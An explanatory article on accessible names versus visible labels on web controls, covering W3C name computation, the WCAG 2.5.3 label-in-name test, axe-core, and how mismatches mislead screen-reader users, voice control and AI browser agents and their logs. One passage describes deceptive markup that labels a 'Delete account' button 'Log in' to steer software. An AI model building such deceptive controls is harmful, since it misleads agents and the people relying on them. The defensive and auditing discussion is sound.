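# When the accessible name of a control differs from its visible label, and what that does to records of agent actions

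## How a control gets the name that software reads

Most buttons, links and text fields on a web page have two pieces of text. The visible label is what a sighted person reads on or beside the control. The accessible name is the text that software, such as a screen reader for blind users, uses to identify the control. The two usually match, because the browser takes the name from the visible text. But a web developer can also set the name separately, so the two can differ. Many AI agents that operate web pages use the accessible name to choose what to click, and many logs of their actions record that name, so a log can identify a button by text that did not appear on the screen.

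A sign-in button will serve as the example:

```html
<button aria-label="Log in">Sign in</button>
```

A person looking at the page sees a button labeled "Sign in", but the button's `aria-label` attribute, which does not show on the screen, gives it the accessible name "Log in". This attribute is part of ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of HTML attributes that page authors use to set or override the information that assistive software receives.

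### The accessibility tree and its readers

A browser first parses a page's HTML into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM. From the DOM it builds a parallel structure, the accessibility tree. In W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, this tree consists of accessible objects, each with a role, states and properties. The role is the kind of control: button, link, checkbox. States are conditions such as "checked" or "disabled". The name is one of the properties. The entry for the sign-in button, in the layout that the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* uses for a similar button, is short:

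```
role:  button
name:  Log in
state: focusable
```

Browsers build the accessibility tree for people who cannot use a screen, mouse or keyboard in the usual way. Hidde (2019) recounts in *How accessibility trees inform assistive tech* that assistive programs once relied on optical character recognition to read the screen, and later took the markup straight from the browser. Operating systems now offer accessibility APIs, which let one program inspect and operate another's controls. Chromium's *Accessibility Overview*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser behind Chrome, lists software that uses these APIs, including screen readers, magnifiers, voice control, and switch access for people who work a computer with a few physical switches.

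When a user says "Next", voice control software searches the accessibility tree for a control with that name and activates it through the browser. The example button has the visible label "Sign in" but the accessible name "Log in", so a user who says "Click Sign in" may get no response. Saying "Log in" would work, but nothing on the screen suggests it. The label-in-name rule in W3C's accessibility guidelines exists mainly for people who use voice control.

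Test scripts and password managers also use the accessibility APIs, according to Chromium. AI agents came later, and one advantage for them is that the accessibility tree is short. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which describes a year of running a commercial agent, gives the example of a form field for "Total Weight (kg)". The field's HTML runs to more than 100 lines of nested containers and styling hooks, but the field and its heading take up only two entries in the accessibility tree. With fewer tokens to process, a language model is cheaper and faster to run, and it can find the field more easily without the wrappers.

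The main alternative is a screenshot. Vardanyan found that the vision models of late 2025 often missed small targets, such as the 24-pixel day cells of a date picker. Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation tool, therefore gives agents text by default. Playwright's *Snapshots* lists the advantages of text as lower token use, exact targeting and no need for a vision model, but gives no measurements. Vardanyan's own agent, which solved about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, combined the tree with occasional screenshots. Applications that draw their interface on a canvas, such as Google Sheets and Figma, expose no separate controls for their contents, and a text snapshot may not show that a dialog covers the button behind it.

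In Playwright's notation, the example button reaches the agent as a line like this:

```
- button "Log in" [ref=e12]
```

The string in quotation marks in Playwright's snapshots is the accessible name. The reference `e12` is a handle, valid until the page changes. The agent clicks by sending `browser_click { target: "e12" }`, which contains neither the accessible name nor the visible label. A log that describes the target by role and name would print something like `click button "Log in"`, though the visible label, "Sign in", may still appear elsewhere in the stored page state. Vitest, a testing tool with a similar notation, sometimes prints an element's text after a colon.

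### The order in which a browser looks for a name

W3C's accessible name computation gives browsers a common way to choose among the several pieces of text that can be available for one control. W3C published version 1.1 as a Recommendation, its term for an endorsed standard, in December 2018. The steps below follow the 20 May 2026 draft of version 1.2, which W3C can still change.

The browser returns an empty string as the name if the element's role does not allow one, or if the element is hidden and no other element's label refers to it. Otherwise, it searches the possible sources of a name, and for most controls it stops at the first one that yields text.

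`aria-labelledby` has the highest priority, overriding `aria-label`, any native label and the control's own text. It lists the identifiers of other elements on the page. The browser computes the text of each element in the listed order and joins the results with spaces. If the sign-in button's `aria-labelledby` pointed to a heading that reads "Members' area", the button's name would be "Members' area", not "Log in" or "Sign in". If the identifiers match nothing or the resulting text is empty, the browser tries the next source.

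When a control sits inside another control's label, such as a number box in the middle of "Remind me in 5 minutes", the browser inserts the inner control's current value into the outer control's name. This rule does not apply to the sign-in button, which is not inside another control's label.

The browser checks `aria-label` next, and in the example the search ends there. If the attribute's value contains more than blank space, the browser uses it as the whole name. It does not add the value to the visible text, though WebAIM's *Decoding Label and Name for Accessibility* explains that people often assume it does. The button still shows "Sign in", but the browser stops looking for a name before it reaches those words.

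If a control has no ARIA label, the browser takes the name from HTML's own elements and attributes. MDN's *Accessible name*, a reference page for web developers, lists several of these, including the `label` element for form fields, the `legend` of a group of fields, the `caption` of a table and the `alt` text of an image. An image of a grape with `alt="banana"` has the name "banana". The details vary by element, and W3C lists them in a companion specification for HTML.

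The control's own content comes next. Some elements, including buttons and links, can take their names from the text inside them, which is how an ordinary sign-in button gets the name "Sign in". The browser includes text that a stylesheet inserts before or after the content, and it applies the same rules to each nested element. An ARIA label on a nested element can therefore replace one fragment of the visible text and leave the rest unchanged. The heading of Vardanyan's weight field shows "Total Weight (kg)" and an asterisk, and the asterisk carries `aria-label="Required question"`. The field takes its name from that heading through `aria-labelledby`, so the agent receives a text box named "Total Weight (kg) Required question".

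The `title` attribute, which produces a tooltip, supplies the name only when no other source does. If the control already has a name, the browser can use the title as the accessible description, supplementary text that comes after the name.

The table shows how the order applies when the markup of the sign-in button changes slightly. In every example, the element with the identifier `area` contains "Members' area", and no element has the identifier `gone`.

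| Markup | Accessible name | Name source |
|---|---|---|
| `<button>Sign in</button>` | Sign in | own content |
| `<button title="Enter">Sign in</button>` | Sign in | own content |
| `<button aria-label="Log in">Sign in</button>` | Log in | `aria-label` |
| `<button aria-label=" ">Sign in</button>` | Sign in | own content, since the label is blank |
| `<button aria-labelledby="area" aria-label="Log in">Sign in</button>` | Members' area | `aria-labelledby` |
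| `<button aria-labelledby="gone" aria-label="Log in">Sign in</button>` | Log in | `aria-label`, since the reference fails |
| `<button title="Sign in"><img src="key.png" alt=""></button>` | Sign in | `title` |
| `<button><img src="key.png" alt=""></button>` | (empty) | none |

The computed name is a plain string with no record of which step produced it. "Sign in" looks the same in a snapshot whether it came from the button's text or from a tooltip. To find the source, someone has to read the HTML or use a tool such as Chrome's developer tools, which, according to WebAIM, show the candidate names and the one the browser used.

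No step in computing the name compares it with what is on the screen. W3C's rules also define "hidden" narrowly. Fully transparent text does not count as hidden, and neither does text that sits off the edge of the screen or behind another object. Off-screen text can name a visible control. Text that does count as hidden can also enter a name if `aria-labelledby` points to it.

### How the role is set

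The procedure for determining a control's role is simpler. An HTML element with a matching ARIA role has that role by default, so a `button` element is a button and an `a` element with an address is a link. An author can replace this default with the `role` attribute. If the attribute lists several roles, the browser uses the first valid one, as Siteimprove's *Semantic role* explains. If none is valid, the browser uses the default, so `<table role="foo">` remains a table.

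Adding `role="link"` to the example would change the agent's line to `link "Log in"`, but the button could look the same on screen. W3C's *ARIA in HTML* (2026) permits authors to give a `button` element any of 14 other roles, including link, and forbids the rest. It gives `<button role="heading">search</button>` as an example of a wrong role. However, W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2026) generally instructs browsers to expose the author's role in place of the native one, even in some cases where a conformance checker would report an error.

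Browsers do not check whether an element behaves according to its role, and W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) does not require them to. A plain box with `role="button"` and no script behind it appears in the accessibility tree as a button but does nothing when clicked.

Browsers protect some of a control's states from incorrect ARIA markup, but they don't protect its name. If a native HTML checkbox is ticked and the author has also written `aria-checked="false"`, the browser must ignore the ARIA attribute and report the real state. The author can still override the checkbox's name with any text.

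### Missing names and wrong names

A control's name is missing when the computation returns an empty string. The last row of the table shows a typical case, a button with only a picture of a key and no text alternative. The agent receives `- button [ref=e12]`, with no quoted name. Vardanyan found unlabeled buttons like this in well-known form builders, where they opened date pickers and dropdown lists. The agent may have to guess what the button does, but both the agent and anyone who reads the log later can see that the name is missing.

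A control can have a visible label and still have no name. If the word "Email" stands beside a text field but no markup connects the two, the field has no name unless another source supplies one. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* treats this as failing both the requirement that a control have a name and the requirement that the name contain the visible label.

A wrong name is harder to notice, because the line looks complete. An agent reads `button "Log in"` whether the screen shows "Sign in", "Sign out" or "Delete account". A difference between the accessible name and the visible label is called a name mismatch. "Log in" for "Sign in" is about as mild as a mismatch gets, because the two mean the same thing and an agent told to sign in will probably press the right button. It still causes problems for a person using speech control and for a reviewer who searches the log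 for the words in the screenshot. A name can also be wrong when the control has no visible text, as when an arrow that leads back has the name "Next", and comparing names with visible text would miss that error.

Wrong names come from authoring error, staleness or deception. Authoring errors occur when developers misunderstand the rules above. WebAIM gives the example of a link that shows "Apply now" beside a small PDF icon. The developer adds `aria-label="PDF"` to describe the icon, believing that the browser will combine the two texts. Instead, the link's name becomes "PDF", and its purpose disappears from the accessibility tree.

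A stale name was once right but no longer is. If a script changes the example button's visible text to "Sign out" after the user signs in but leaves `aria-label="Log in"` in place, the name becomes a stale label that describes the opposite of what the button does. An agent can also have a stale snapshot, meaning that its copy of the page is out of date even though the page itself is correct. Chromium keeps a cached copy of the accessibility tree that can lag the page by a fraction of a second, and an agent's snapshot gets older while the model decides what to do. Playwright reduces this risk by returning a fresh snapshot after most actions and rejecting references it can no longer find.

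A deceptive author wants software to act on one text while people read another. A button that shows "Delete account" and carries `aria-label="Log in"` uses the same attribute as the harmless example, and the browser processes it the same way. A careless or outdated label would produce an identical line in the snapshot, so to tell which of these occurred, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the tree, such as a screenshot, the page's HTML or its earlier versions.

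## The WCAG label-in-name rule and the software test for it

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible websites, require a control's accessible name to contain its visible label (Success Criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name). Browsers do not compare the two, so page authors are responsible for meeting this requirement. Accessibility scanners can check part of it automatically with a containment test. The test catches a button that shows "Sign in" but has the name "Log in". It passes a button that shows "Delete" but has the name "Delete draft only", although the two texts describe different actions.

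### What the criterion requires

Success Criterion 2.5.3 covers controls "with labels that include text or images of text". W3C requires that the name of such a control "contains the text that is presented visually". As WebAIM notes, the criterion does not apply to an arrow with no text, because there is no label to compare.

Criterion 2.5.3 is at Level A, the minimum of WCAG's three levels (A, AA and AAA), so a site must meet it to claim conformance at any level. It first appeared in WCAG 2.1, which CSS-Tricks dates to 2018, and still applies in later versions.

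The rule's main purpose is to make spoken commands work. *8.22 WCAG 2.2 Success Criterion 2.5.3*, a guide from the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office, gives the example of a shop page where "Click Buy" fails. W3C also notes that the hidden name still works as a command, so someone can accidentally activate a button by saying words that don't appear on it. Sighted people who use text-to-speech are also affected, since they hear one label while reading another. W3C expects mismatches to be hardest on people with cognitive disabilities, who have to remember a command that differs from the label they see.

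Several laws apply the criterion through technical standards. The European standard, EN 301 549, sets accessibility requirements for digital products and services. Its new version, 4.1.1, became final in September 2026. Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, advises organizations to start moving to it and to WCAG 2.2 at Level AA. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites the new version, it will confer a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities will presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

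A 2024 U.S. Justice Department rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, which includes every Level A criterion. As first published, the rule set compliance dates in April 2026 for governments serving at least 50,000 people and in April 2027 for smaller ones. Later amendments may have changed those dates.

### Which text counts as the label

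A control often has several pieces of text around it, so a tester first has to decide which is the label. W3C recommends counting only the text right next to the control. For a text field or dropdown list in a left-to-right language, that is usually the text just to the left or above. For a checkbox or radio button it is the text to the right, and for a button or tab it is the text inside. An icon used as a button may have its label underneath.

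Headings, instructions and the shared title of a group of fields do not normally count as part of a control's label. If the sign-in button stands under the heading "Members' area", its label is still just "Sign in", so the version of the button that took its name from that heading through `aria-labelledby` fails. W3C argues that this narrow reading is predictable because developers, testers and users can all identify the same string. A placeholder, the hint inside an empty text field, may count as the label only when no other text is nearby, because a voice-control user would then probably try saying it.

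The label must also express something in human language. Text editors often have buttons marked "B", "I" and "ABC", for bold, italics and spelling. W3C treats these characters as symbols, so the "ABC" button's name should be something like "Check spelling". W3C also treats a ">" used as an arrow as a symbol.

Mathematical formulas are an exception because their symbols do convey meaning. A control that shows "11×3=33" should keep the formula in its name. If the author spells it out using "multiplied by", the name may not match the words of a user who says "eleven times three equals thirty-three".

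Differences in capitalization and most punctuation do not matter, because people generally don't speak them. A field with the label "First Name:" may have the name "first name", and a button that shows "Next…" may have the name "Next". The name may also leave out text in parentheses. A field with the label "Date (YYYY-MM-DD)" may have the name "Date", as long as the page conveys the required format to assistive software another way, such as in the accessible description.

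W3C's guidance is less settled on word order. W3C lists two confirmed ways to fail the criterion: the name does not contain the label, or a control with a visible label has no name. It includes names that reorder the label's words or insert other words among them only as potential future additions to the list. W3C says only that web authors should preferably match capitals that mark an abbreviation, because the difference can matter to screen reader users.

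### How the test compares the two texts

W3C also publishes test procedures for its criteria, called Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) rules. The rule for this criterion, *Proposed Visible label is part of accessible name*, is still a proposal, and testers may use other methods.

The procedure first selects elements with one of twelve roles that can take their name from their content, such as button, link, checkbox, tab and menu item. Each element must also contain visible text and have an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby` attribute. Without either attribute, a button normally takes its name from the text inside it, so its name and visible label match automatically.

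Two further conditions exclude controls with difficult language. Neither text may contain an abbreviation, and any word that appears in both must be spelled and hyphenated the same way. The criterion can still apply to excluded controls, but a person has to judge them. W3C's examples do not follow the first condition consistently. W3C counts a link that shows "W C A G" and has the name "WCAG" as a failure, although the text is an abbreviation.

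The next step is to collect the accessible name and, in document order, the visible text inside the element. Text counts as visible if making it fully transparent would change at least one pixel on the page, including the parts a user has to scroll to. For example, if a link contains "Download gizmo specification" but "gizmo" is clipped so that only screen readers receive it, the visible text is "Download specification".

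Authors can also do the reverse and use the `aria-hidden` attribute to remove a word from the accessibility tree while leaving it on the screen. The test still counts that word because a sighted person can read it.

The test then breaks both strings into words, as follows:

1. Remove parentheses and everything inside them.
2. Remove differences of case, and convert characters to a standard form so that different encodings of the same character match.
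3. Replace with a space every character that is not a letter or digit, and every character that serves as a picture or symbol.
4. Split the result into words. Spaces are enough for English, but Thai, Chinese and Japanese need their own rules.

The control passes if the label's words form an unbroken run within the name's words. For a label with words L₁ to Lₘ, the name must have m consecutive words that equal L₁ to Lₘ in the same order. The name can have extra words before or after the run, but not inside it. For two of the buttons discussed so far, the comparison looks like this:

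```
label:  "Sign in"            ->  sign | in
name:   "Log in"             ->  log | in
result: fail

label:  "Delete"             ->  delete
name:   "Delete draft only"  ->  delete | draft | only
result: pass
```

The next table gives four passing and four failing examples from W3C.

| Visible label | Accessible name | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Page | Next Page in the list | pass | the extra words follow the label |
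| ACT rules | act Rules | pass | case does not count |
| Next… | Next | pass | punctuation does not count |
| Search by date (YYYY-MM-DD) | Search by date | pass | text in parentheses does not count |
| The full label | the full | fail | "label" is missing |
| Discover It | Discover Italy | fail | "it" and "italy" are different words |
| Download specification | Download the specification | fail | "the" interrupts the label |
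| 11×3=33 | 11 times 3 equals 33 | fail | "times" and "equals" interrupt the numbers |

A link with the visible label "Discover It" and the accessible name "Discover Italy" fails because the test compares whole words. A test that only compared characters would pass the link, since "Discover Italy" starts with "Discover It".

Failing "Download the specification" is stricter than W3C's guidance supports, since the guidance lists inserted words only as a potential future failure. The test is just as strict with numbers. A link that shows the telephone number 123.555.0123 fails if its name is "1 2 3. 5 5 5. 0 1 2 3". A developer might space the digits that way to make a screen reader read them one at a time. The digits and their order are the same, but the test treats the label as three words and the name as ten.

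### Icon fonts and symbols

Some websites draw their icons with a special font. The document contains an ordinary word such as "search", and the font displays a magnifying glass in its place. If the button's name were "Find", a simple comparison would report a mismatch, even though nobody looking at the page sees the word "search". W3C's test treats the word as a picture and ignores it. This leaves the label with no words, so the button passes whatever its name is.

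The same happens with a button that shows "X" to mean "close". W3C's example names this button "anything", and the button passes. A different WCAG criterion, which requires text alternatives for pictures and symbols, would have to catch the bad name.

Whether a character is a symbol depends on its use. "X" closes a window on one page and may be the name of a size or a company on another. W3C acknowledges that this step often requires judgment, which makes it hard to automate fully.

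### The axe-core rule

Axe-core, a widely used open-source testing engine from the accessibility company Deque, has its own version of the test, `label-content-name-mismatch`. Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* describes the rule as of axe-core 4.11. The rule covers the same twelve roles as W3C's test, plus search boxes, and examines only controls that have visible text and one of the two ARIA attributes. To pass, a control's complete visible text must match its name or appear within it in the same order. Deque University rates the impact of a failure on users as serious.

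This rule was off by default in axe-core for more than seven years. Fiers (2019), in *Axe-core 3.2 is coming soon*, introduced it with the tag "experimental" and told users to enable that tag to run it. In a GitHub issue, a user describes building a page from the rule's failing examples and scanning it with Deque's browser extension, which found none of them. A maintainer replied that the extension did not run experimental rules by default. With those rules enabled, the same page produced three violations.

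Axe-core began enabling the rule by default on October 22, 2026, with version 4.14.0 (Fiers, 2026, *Find Label in Name issues in every scan with Axe-core 4.14.0*). A clean report from an earlier version may mean only that nobody switched the test on. Fiers gives the failing example of a button that shows "Home" but has the name "Homepage". "Home" appears in "Homepage", but not as a separate word, so axe-core's result agrees with W3C's whole-word approach.

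The long experimental period is probably due to the risk of false positives. Deque's policy is to treat every false positive in axe-core as a bug, and this rule is prone to them because software has to decide which characters are symbols and which words a person can see. In 2026, Deque was still correcting how the rule identifies visible words. The release notes in *npm axe-core 4.12.0* list a fix that makes the rule exclude invisible text.

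A notification counter can cause a false alarm. Suppose a button displays "Notifications" with a small "3" beside it, and its `aria-label` is "Notifications". The voice command "Click Notifications" should work, but the name does not contain the full visible text, "Notifications 3". squirrelscan's *Visible label missing from the accessible name*, a page about another scanner's version of the rule, calls this the usual false positive and suggests either hiding the counter from the accessibility tree with `aria-hidden` or adding the number to the name.

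Only the second remedy passes W3C's test, which counts text that `aria-hidden` removes from the accessibility tree. Scanners can therefore give different results for the same button, so a report should state which tool and version produced each result.

W3C's draft page *Axe-core ACT Implementation* reports that axe-core gave the expected result on 12 of W3C's 13 examples and could not determine a result for the other. These results come from a test report that Deque published, which includes axe-core's experimental rules and covers an earlier version of W3C's test. The current version has 36 examples, many of them about numbers, spacing and hidden text, so the old score is weak evidence of how axe-core would perform on those harder cases.

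### Why the rule allows extra words

W3C advises authors to make the accessible name match the visible label where practical. The criterion requires only that the name contain the label's text, because extra words in a name can help people who cannot see the page.

If each item in a list of ten has its own "Delete" button, a sighted person can tell from the layout which button belongs to which item, but someone who moves from button to button with a screen reader may hear "Delete" ten times. Rocket Validator, which sells scanning software, gives the example of a button that shows "Delete" and has the name "Delete item 3". The longer name identifies the item and still contains the word that a voice user would say, but a rule requiring the label and name to be identical would forbid it.

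W3C recommends putting the label at the start of the name, and squirrelscan likewise advises putting any added context after the visible words. This is only a best practice, so a name with the label in the middle or at the end also passes.

Authors could instead keep the name identical to the label and put the context in the accessible description, as W3C suggests for instructions and headings. This would allow a stricter rule while keeping the context for people who use screen readers. However, software that receives only roles and names would not get that context. An AI agent working from snapshot lines like `button "Delete" [ref=e12]` would see ten buttons with the same name and would have to tell them apart by their surroundings.

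### What a pass proves

If a page fails W3C's test, it does not satisfy the criterion. If it passes, or if the test finds no element to examine, the criterion "needs further testing".

If a control passes, the words of its label, as they stand in the document, also appear together in its name. This helps with voice control and with searching a log for words from a screenshot. But the name and the label may still differ in meaning. All the buttons in the next table would pass W3C's test under the procedure above.

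| Visible label | Accessible name | Words compared |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Delete draft only | "delete" within "delete draft only" |
| Save | Do not save | "save" within "do not save" |
| +1 | −1 | "1" within "1" |
| 11×3=33 | 11+3=33 | "11 3 33" within "11 3 33" |
| Dune (1984 film) | Dune (2021 film) | "dune" within "dune" |

The first two pass because the name may have extra words. If the "Delete" button deletes a whole account, the name "Delete draft only" makes a destructive action look minor to anyone who reads only the name. The recommendation to start with the label would rule out "Do not save" but not "Delete draft only". That name has the same form as "Delete item 3", a label followed by more detail. Word matching cannot determine whether the detail is true, so someone has to check what the button does.

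The other three pass because the test discards characters that carry meaning. It replaces plus and minus signs with spaces, so a button that raises a quantity can pass with the name of the button that lowers it. For the formula, the test fails a name that correctly reads it out in words but passes one that gives a different, false equation.

W3C cites the two *Dune* films as exceptions to its assumption that text in parentheses is safe to ignore. It says the assumption almost always holds in English but often fails in other languages. German uses parentheses to combine two forms of a word, and Arabic often uses them as quotation marks. W3C expects such cases to cause missed problems more often than false alarms.

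A name can fail the test without being misleading. For example, the name "Log in" fails for a control labelled "Sign in", and "Download the specification" fails for one labelled "Download specification", though both mismatches are mild. The test reliably checks whether words match, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a name misled an agent has to compare the meanings separately.

### Mismatches outside the test's reach

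The test skips many controls. Text fields are the largest gap, because the text inside a field is its value and the label is next to it. In W3C's example, an email field contains the word "Contact" and has the label "E-mail" above it. The field's name is also "E-mail", which is correct, but the test would skip the field even if its name were "Phone". The criterion still applies to such fields, so a person or a different tool has to compare the name with the neighboring text.

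A mismatch can also come from an ARIA label on an element nested inside a button, like the label on the asterisk in Vardanyan's weight field. W3C's test skips the button if the button itself has no ARIA attribute, even though its name may no longer match its visible label.

The words that the test does compare come from the document. Neither W3C's procedure nor axe-core's reads a label off the finished picture of the page, as a person does, so the two can differ in several ways:

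- **Pictures of words.** The criterion covers images of text, but W3C's test does not take the words in them into account. A button whose label is a picture of the word "Delete" may need a manual check.
- **Text from a stylesheet.** A stylesheet can insert "Don't " in front of a button's own text, "Save". W3C's definition of visible text covers only text in the document, so the name "Save" would pass while the screen shows "Don't Save".
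- **Rearranged words.** A stylesheet can also display words in a different order from the document. W3C's test assumes that this has not happened.
- **Altered letters.** A font can draw one letter in place of another, so that the document and the name agree with each other but not with the screen.

Each scan also covers only the page's state at the time. A scanner that isn't signed in will pass a button whose text and `aria-label` are both "Sign in", even if signing in changes the text to "Sign out" and leaves the `aria-label` stale.

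## How pages end up with wrong names by accident

A control can get a wrong name by accident when a developer copies a button and changes only its visible text, or when a translator receives the visible text but not the attributes. Such errors can last a long time because the page looks right and works with a mouse. Both people who use assistive software and AI agents run into them.

### A label copied from another component

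Suppose a developer at an online shop needs an "Add to wishlist" button. The developer copies the "Add to cart" button, connects it to the wishlist and changes the visible text, but overlooks the `aria-label`:

```html
<button aria-label="Add to cart">Add to wishlist</button>
```

```
screen:  Add to wishlist
tree:    button "Add to cart"
```

An agent that has to buy the item may click this button and put the item on the wishlist instead. The log will show a click on "Add to cart", but the cart will be empty. A reviewer with only the log might blame the shop's cart or conclude that the agent gave up too early.

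Shared components can spread the same mistake across a whole site. Many sites build their buttons from one template, and the template may have a default label. In React, a common JavaScript library for building pages, it could look like this:

```jsx
function IconButton({ children, label = "Close" }) {
  return <button aria-label={label}>{children}</button>;
}

<IconButton>Undo</IconButton>
```

The template gives buttons the default accessible name "Close", probably because its author had in mind a button that shows only an "×". Another developer then used it for a button with text and did not set a label, so the page shows "Undo" but the accessibility tree has `button "Close"`. Every button that relies on the default gets that name.

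Some developers override a name because they think they are improving it. Acquia (2025), a web software company, gives the example of a link that shows "Web Content Accessibility Guidelines" but has the shorter `aria-label` "WCAG". Accessibility Insights, Microsoft's testing tool, has the opposite example, a shop link with the long name "Shop our complete line of children's outerwear". An agent would probably understand both names, but they can still make speech commands fail.

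### A mute button that keeps its first label

A video player's sound button shows "Mute" while the sound is on and "Unmute" while it is off. Its developer gave it an `aria-label` and wrote a script that changes only the visible text:

```html
<button aria-label="Mute">Mute</button>
```

```js
button.onclick = () => {
  video.muted = !video.muted;
  button.textContent = video.muted ? "Unmute" : "Mute";
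};
```

The name and the visible label match until someone presses the button. After one press they differ:

```
screen:  Unmute
tree:    button "Mute"
```

Suppose an agent has to make sure a video is muted, and a person has already muted it. The agent finds a button named "Mute", clicks it and turns the sound back on. The log line, `click button "Mute"`, looks like a correct step. A fresh snapshot would not have helped, because the live page did not update the button's name when the person muted the video.

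The developer could delete the `aria-label`, so that the browser takes the name from the text and the two always change together. Another option is to keep "Mute" as both the visible label and the name, and let the `aria-pressed` attribute report whether muting is on:

```
sound on:   button "Mute"
sound off:  button "Mute" [pressed]
```

When a mute button shows whether it is on through its pressed state, a name that never changes is correct, but a reviewer needs the pressed state to know what a click did. A log that stores only the role and name would have the same line for muting and unmuting. Some developers change the name and the pressed state together, which produces `button "Unmute" [pressed]`. That could mean either that the sound is off or that "unmute" is switched on.

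### A reference to hidden or outdated text

A name that comes from another element through `aria-labelledby` can go wrong when someone edits that element or forgets about it. Suppose a project page once had a visible heading, "Archive project", that named the button below it. In a redesign, the team hid the heading and gave the button a new function:

```html
<h2 id="task" hidden>Archive project</h2>
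<button aria-labelledby="task">Delete project</button>
```

```
screen:  Delete project
tree:    button "Archive project"
```

The hidden heading still supplies the button's name. This mismatch is more serious than using "WCAG" for the full title, because people can usually restore an archived project but perhaps not a deleted one. Deleting the heading would have been safer than hiding it, because the button would then have taken its name from its own text, "Delete project".

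A reference can also lead to the wrong visible text. Identifiers are supposed to be unique within a page, but a developer who copies a block of markup may copy its identifiers too. Here is a price list with two plans:

```html
<h3 id="plan">Basic</h3>
<button id="choose-1" aria-labelledby="choose-1 plan">Choose</button>

<h3 id="plan">Premium</h3>
<button id="choose-2" aria-labelledby="choose-2 plan">Choose</button>
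```

Suppose a page has a "Choose" button for each of two plans, Basic and Premium, and each button's name should combine its own text with the name of its plan. If the elements containing the plan names share an identifier, the browser uses the first one on the page, so both buttons get the name "Choose Basic". The Premium button still passes the containment test, because its name contains its visible label, "Choose". If an agent bought the Premium plan by mistake, its log would record that it chose Basic.

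Other automated checks can catch the repeated identifier. Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, checks for duplicates among the identifiers that ARIA attributes refer to, and Google gives this check a weight of 10, the highest in the accessibility score. No such check applies to the hidden "Archive project" heading, because its identifier is unique and its markup is valid.

### A translated page with an untranslated label

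A website's translators usually work from a file of text that the developers have extracted from the pages. If the developers wrote an `aria-label` directly into a template, it may not be in that file. The German version of a page could then contain this button:

```html
<button aria-label="Delete">Löschen</button>
```

```
screen:  Löschen
tree:    button "Delete"
```

"Löschen" means "delete", so a language model that reads both languages will probably choose the right button. A German screen reader user hears an English word, perhaps with German pronunciation. Speech commands and log searches that use the visible word can fail, as with "Log in" for "Sign in".

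The untranslated label is also likely to become outdated. If the site later changes the button from deleting to archiving, the translators will receive the new visible text and translate it as "Archivieren". The German team may not know that the English "Delete" is still there.

Browsers can translate pages too. W3C's ARIA specification classes `aria-label` as translatable text, but a particular translation tool may not translate it. A tool that translates only the visible text would create a mismatch that isn't in the site's own HTML. Tools and versions can behave differently, so a reviewer has to test the browser that the agent used.

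Even if the page is correct and the tool translates everything, the agent may have read the page in German while the reviewer's browser shows it in English. The log then contains `button "Löschen"` where the reviewer sees "Delete", though both are correct names for the same button.

### Wrong roles

A control can have the right name and the wrong role. Designers often style a link to look like a button, and some developers then change its role to match:

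```html
<a href="/account/close" role="button">Close account</a>
```

```
screen:  Close account (drawn as a button)
tree:    button "Close account"
```

The element is still a link. A click loads the page at `/account/close`, which may only explain what closing an account involves and ask for confirmation. A reviewer who reads `click button "Close account"` could easily conclude that the agent closed the account. The entry `click link "Close account"` would give the reviewer more reason to check what happened next.

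Giving a link the button role also causes trouble for keyboard users. The space bar activates a button but not a link, so a screen reader user who hears "button" and presses the space bar may only scroll the page. W3C permits `role="button"` on a link but expects the author to add the missing keyboard behavior with a script, so a tool that checks only whether the role is allowed will not report a problem.

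The role `presentation` removes an element's meaning from the accessibility tree but leaves its content. It is meant for markup that serves only layout, such as a table that arranges pictures. If a developer puts it on real headings, the page looks the same, but the tree has no headings:

```html
<h2 role="presentation">Shared files</h2>
<button>Delete all</button>
<h2 role="presentation">My files</h2>
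<button>Delete all</button>
```

```
screen:  two sections, each with a heading and a button
tree:    text "Shared files"
         button "Delete all"
         text "My files"
         button "Delete all"
```

When headings have `role="presentation"`, their text remains, but nothing marks "My files" as the start of a section. An agent has to guess from the order which text belongs to which button, and a screen reader user can no longer jump from heading to heading. On a data table, `role="presentation"` does more damage because the rows and cells also lose their roles, leaving plan names and prices without the rows and columns that connect them.

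Under W3C's rules, browsers ignore `role="presentation"` on anything that can take keyboard focus, so the role cannot turn an ordinary button into plain text.

### Names that the page's author did not write

The person who writes a page often does not write all the names on it. Component libraries come with default labels. A restaurant's booking form or a shop's payment form may come from another company, which can change the labels without telling the site's owner. Scripts can also add or replace labels after the page has loaded.

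Accessibility overlays are commercial scripts that site owners add to their pages to repair accessibility problems automatically. An overlay runs in the visitor's browser, estimates what each element is for, and can write `aria-label`, `role` and `alt` attributes into the DOM, from which the browser builds the accessibility tree. A wrong estimate can therefore give a control a wrong name. Labels added this way are not in the HTML the server sent, so a reviewer who downloads that HTML later will not find them.

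An accessibility overlay has to infer a control's purpose from its appearance and surrounding code. If a button shows only a picture of a key and has no name, an overlay that identifies the picture correctly can name the button "Sign in", which is a great improvement. If the inference is wrong, a button that plainly lacked a name now has an incorrect one that looks complete.

The best-documented dispute about an overlay involves accessiBe, which sells one called accessWidget. In January 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of false advertising. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would make a site meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that its AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. The company also said it rescanned each site every 24 hours to deal with changes.

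The FTC alleged that manual testers found many errors on sites running accessWidget. Several were wrong names, roles or states:

| What the page showed | What a screen reader user got |
|---|---|
| A graphic of a five-star rating | A "previous" button |
| A down payment of 20% in a mortgage calculator | "text" |
| A menu's appetizers | A "dessert" tab reported as selected |
| Filet mignon and bison filets | "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item" |

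On some sites, buttons also marked a menu as open when it was closed, or the reverse. An agent that read the wrong state might skip a click it needed or close a menu it had just opened.

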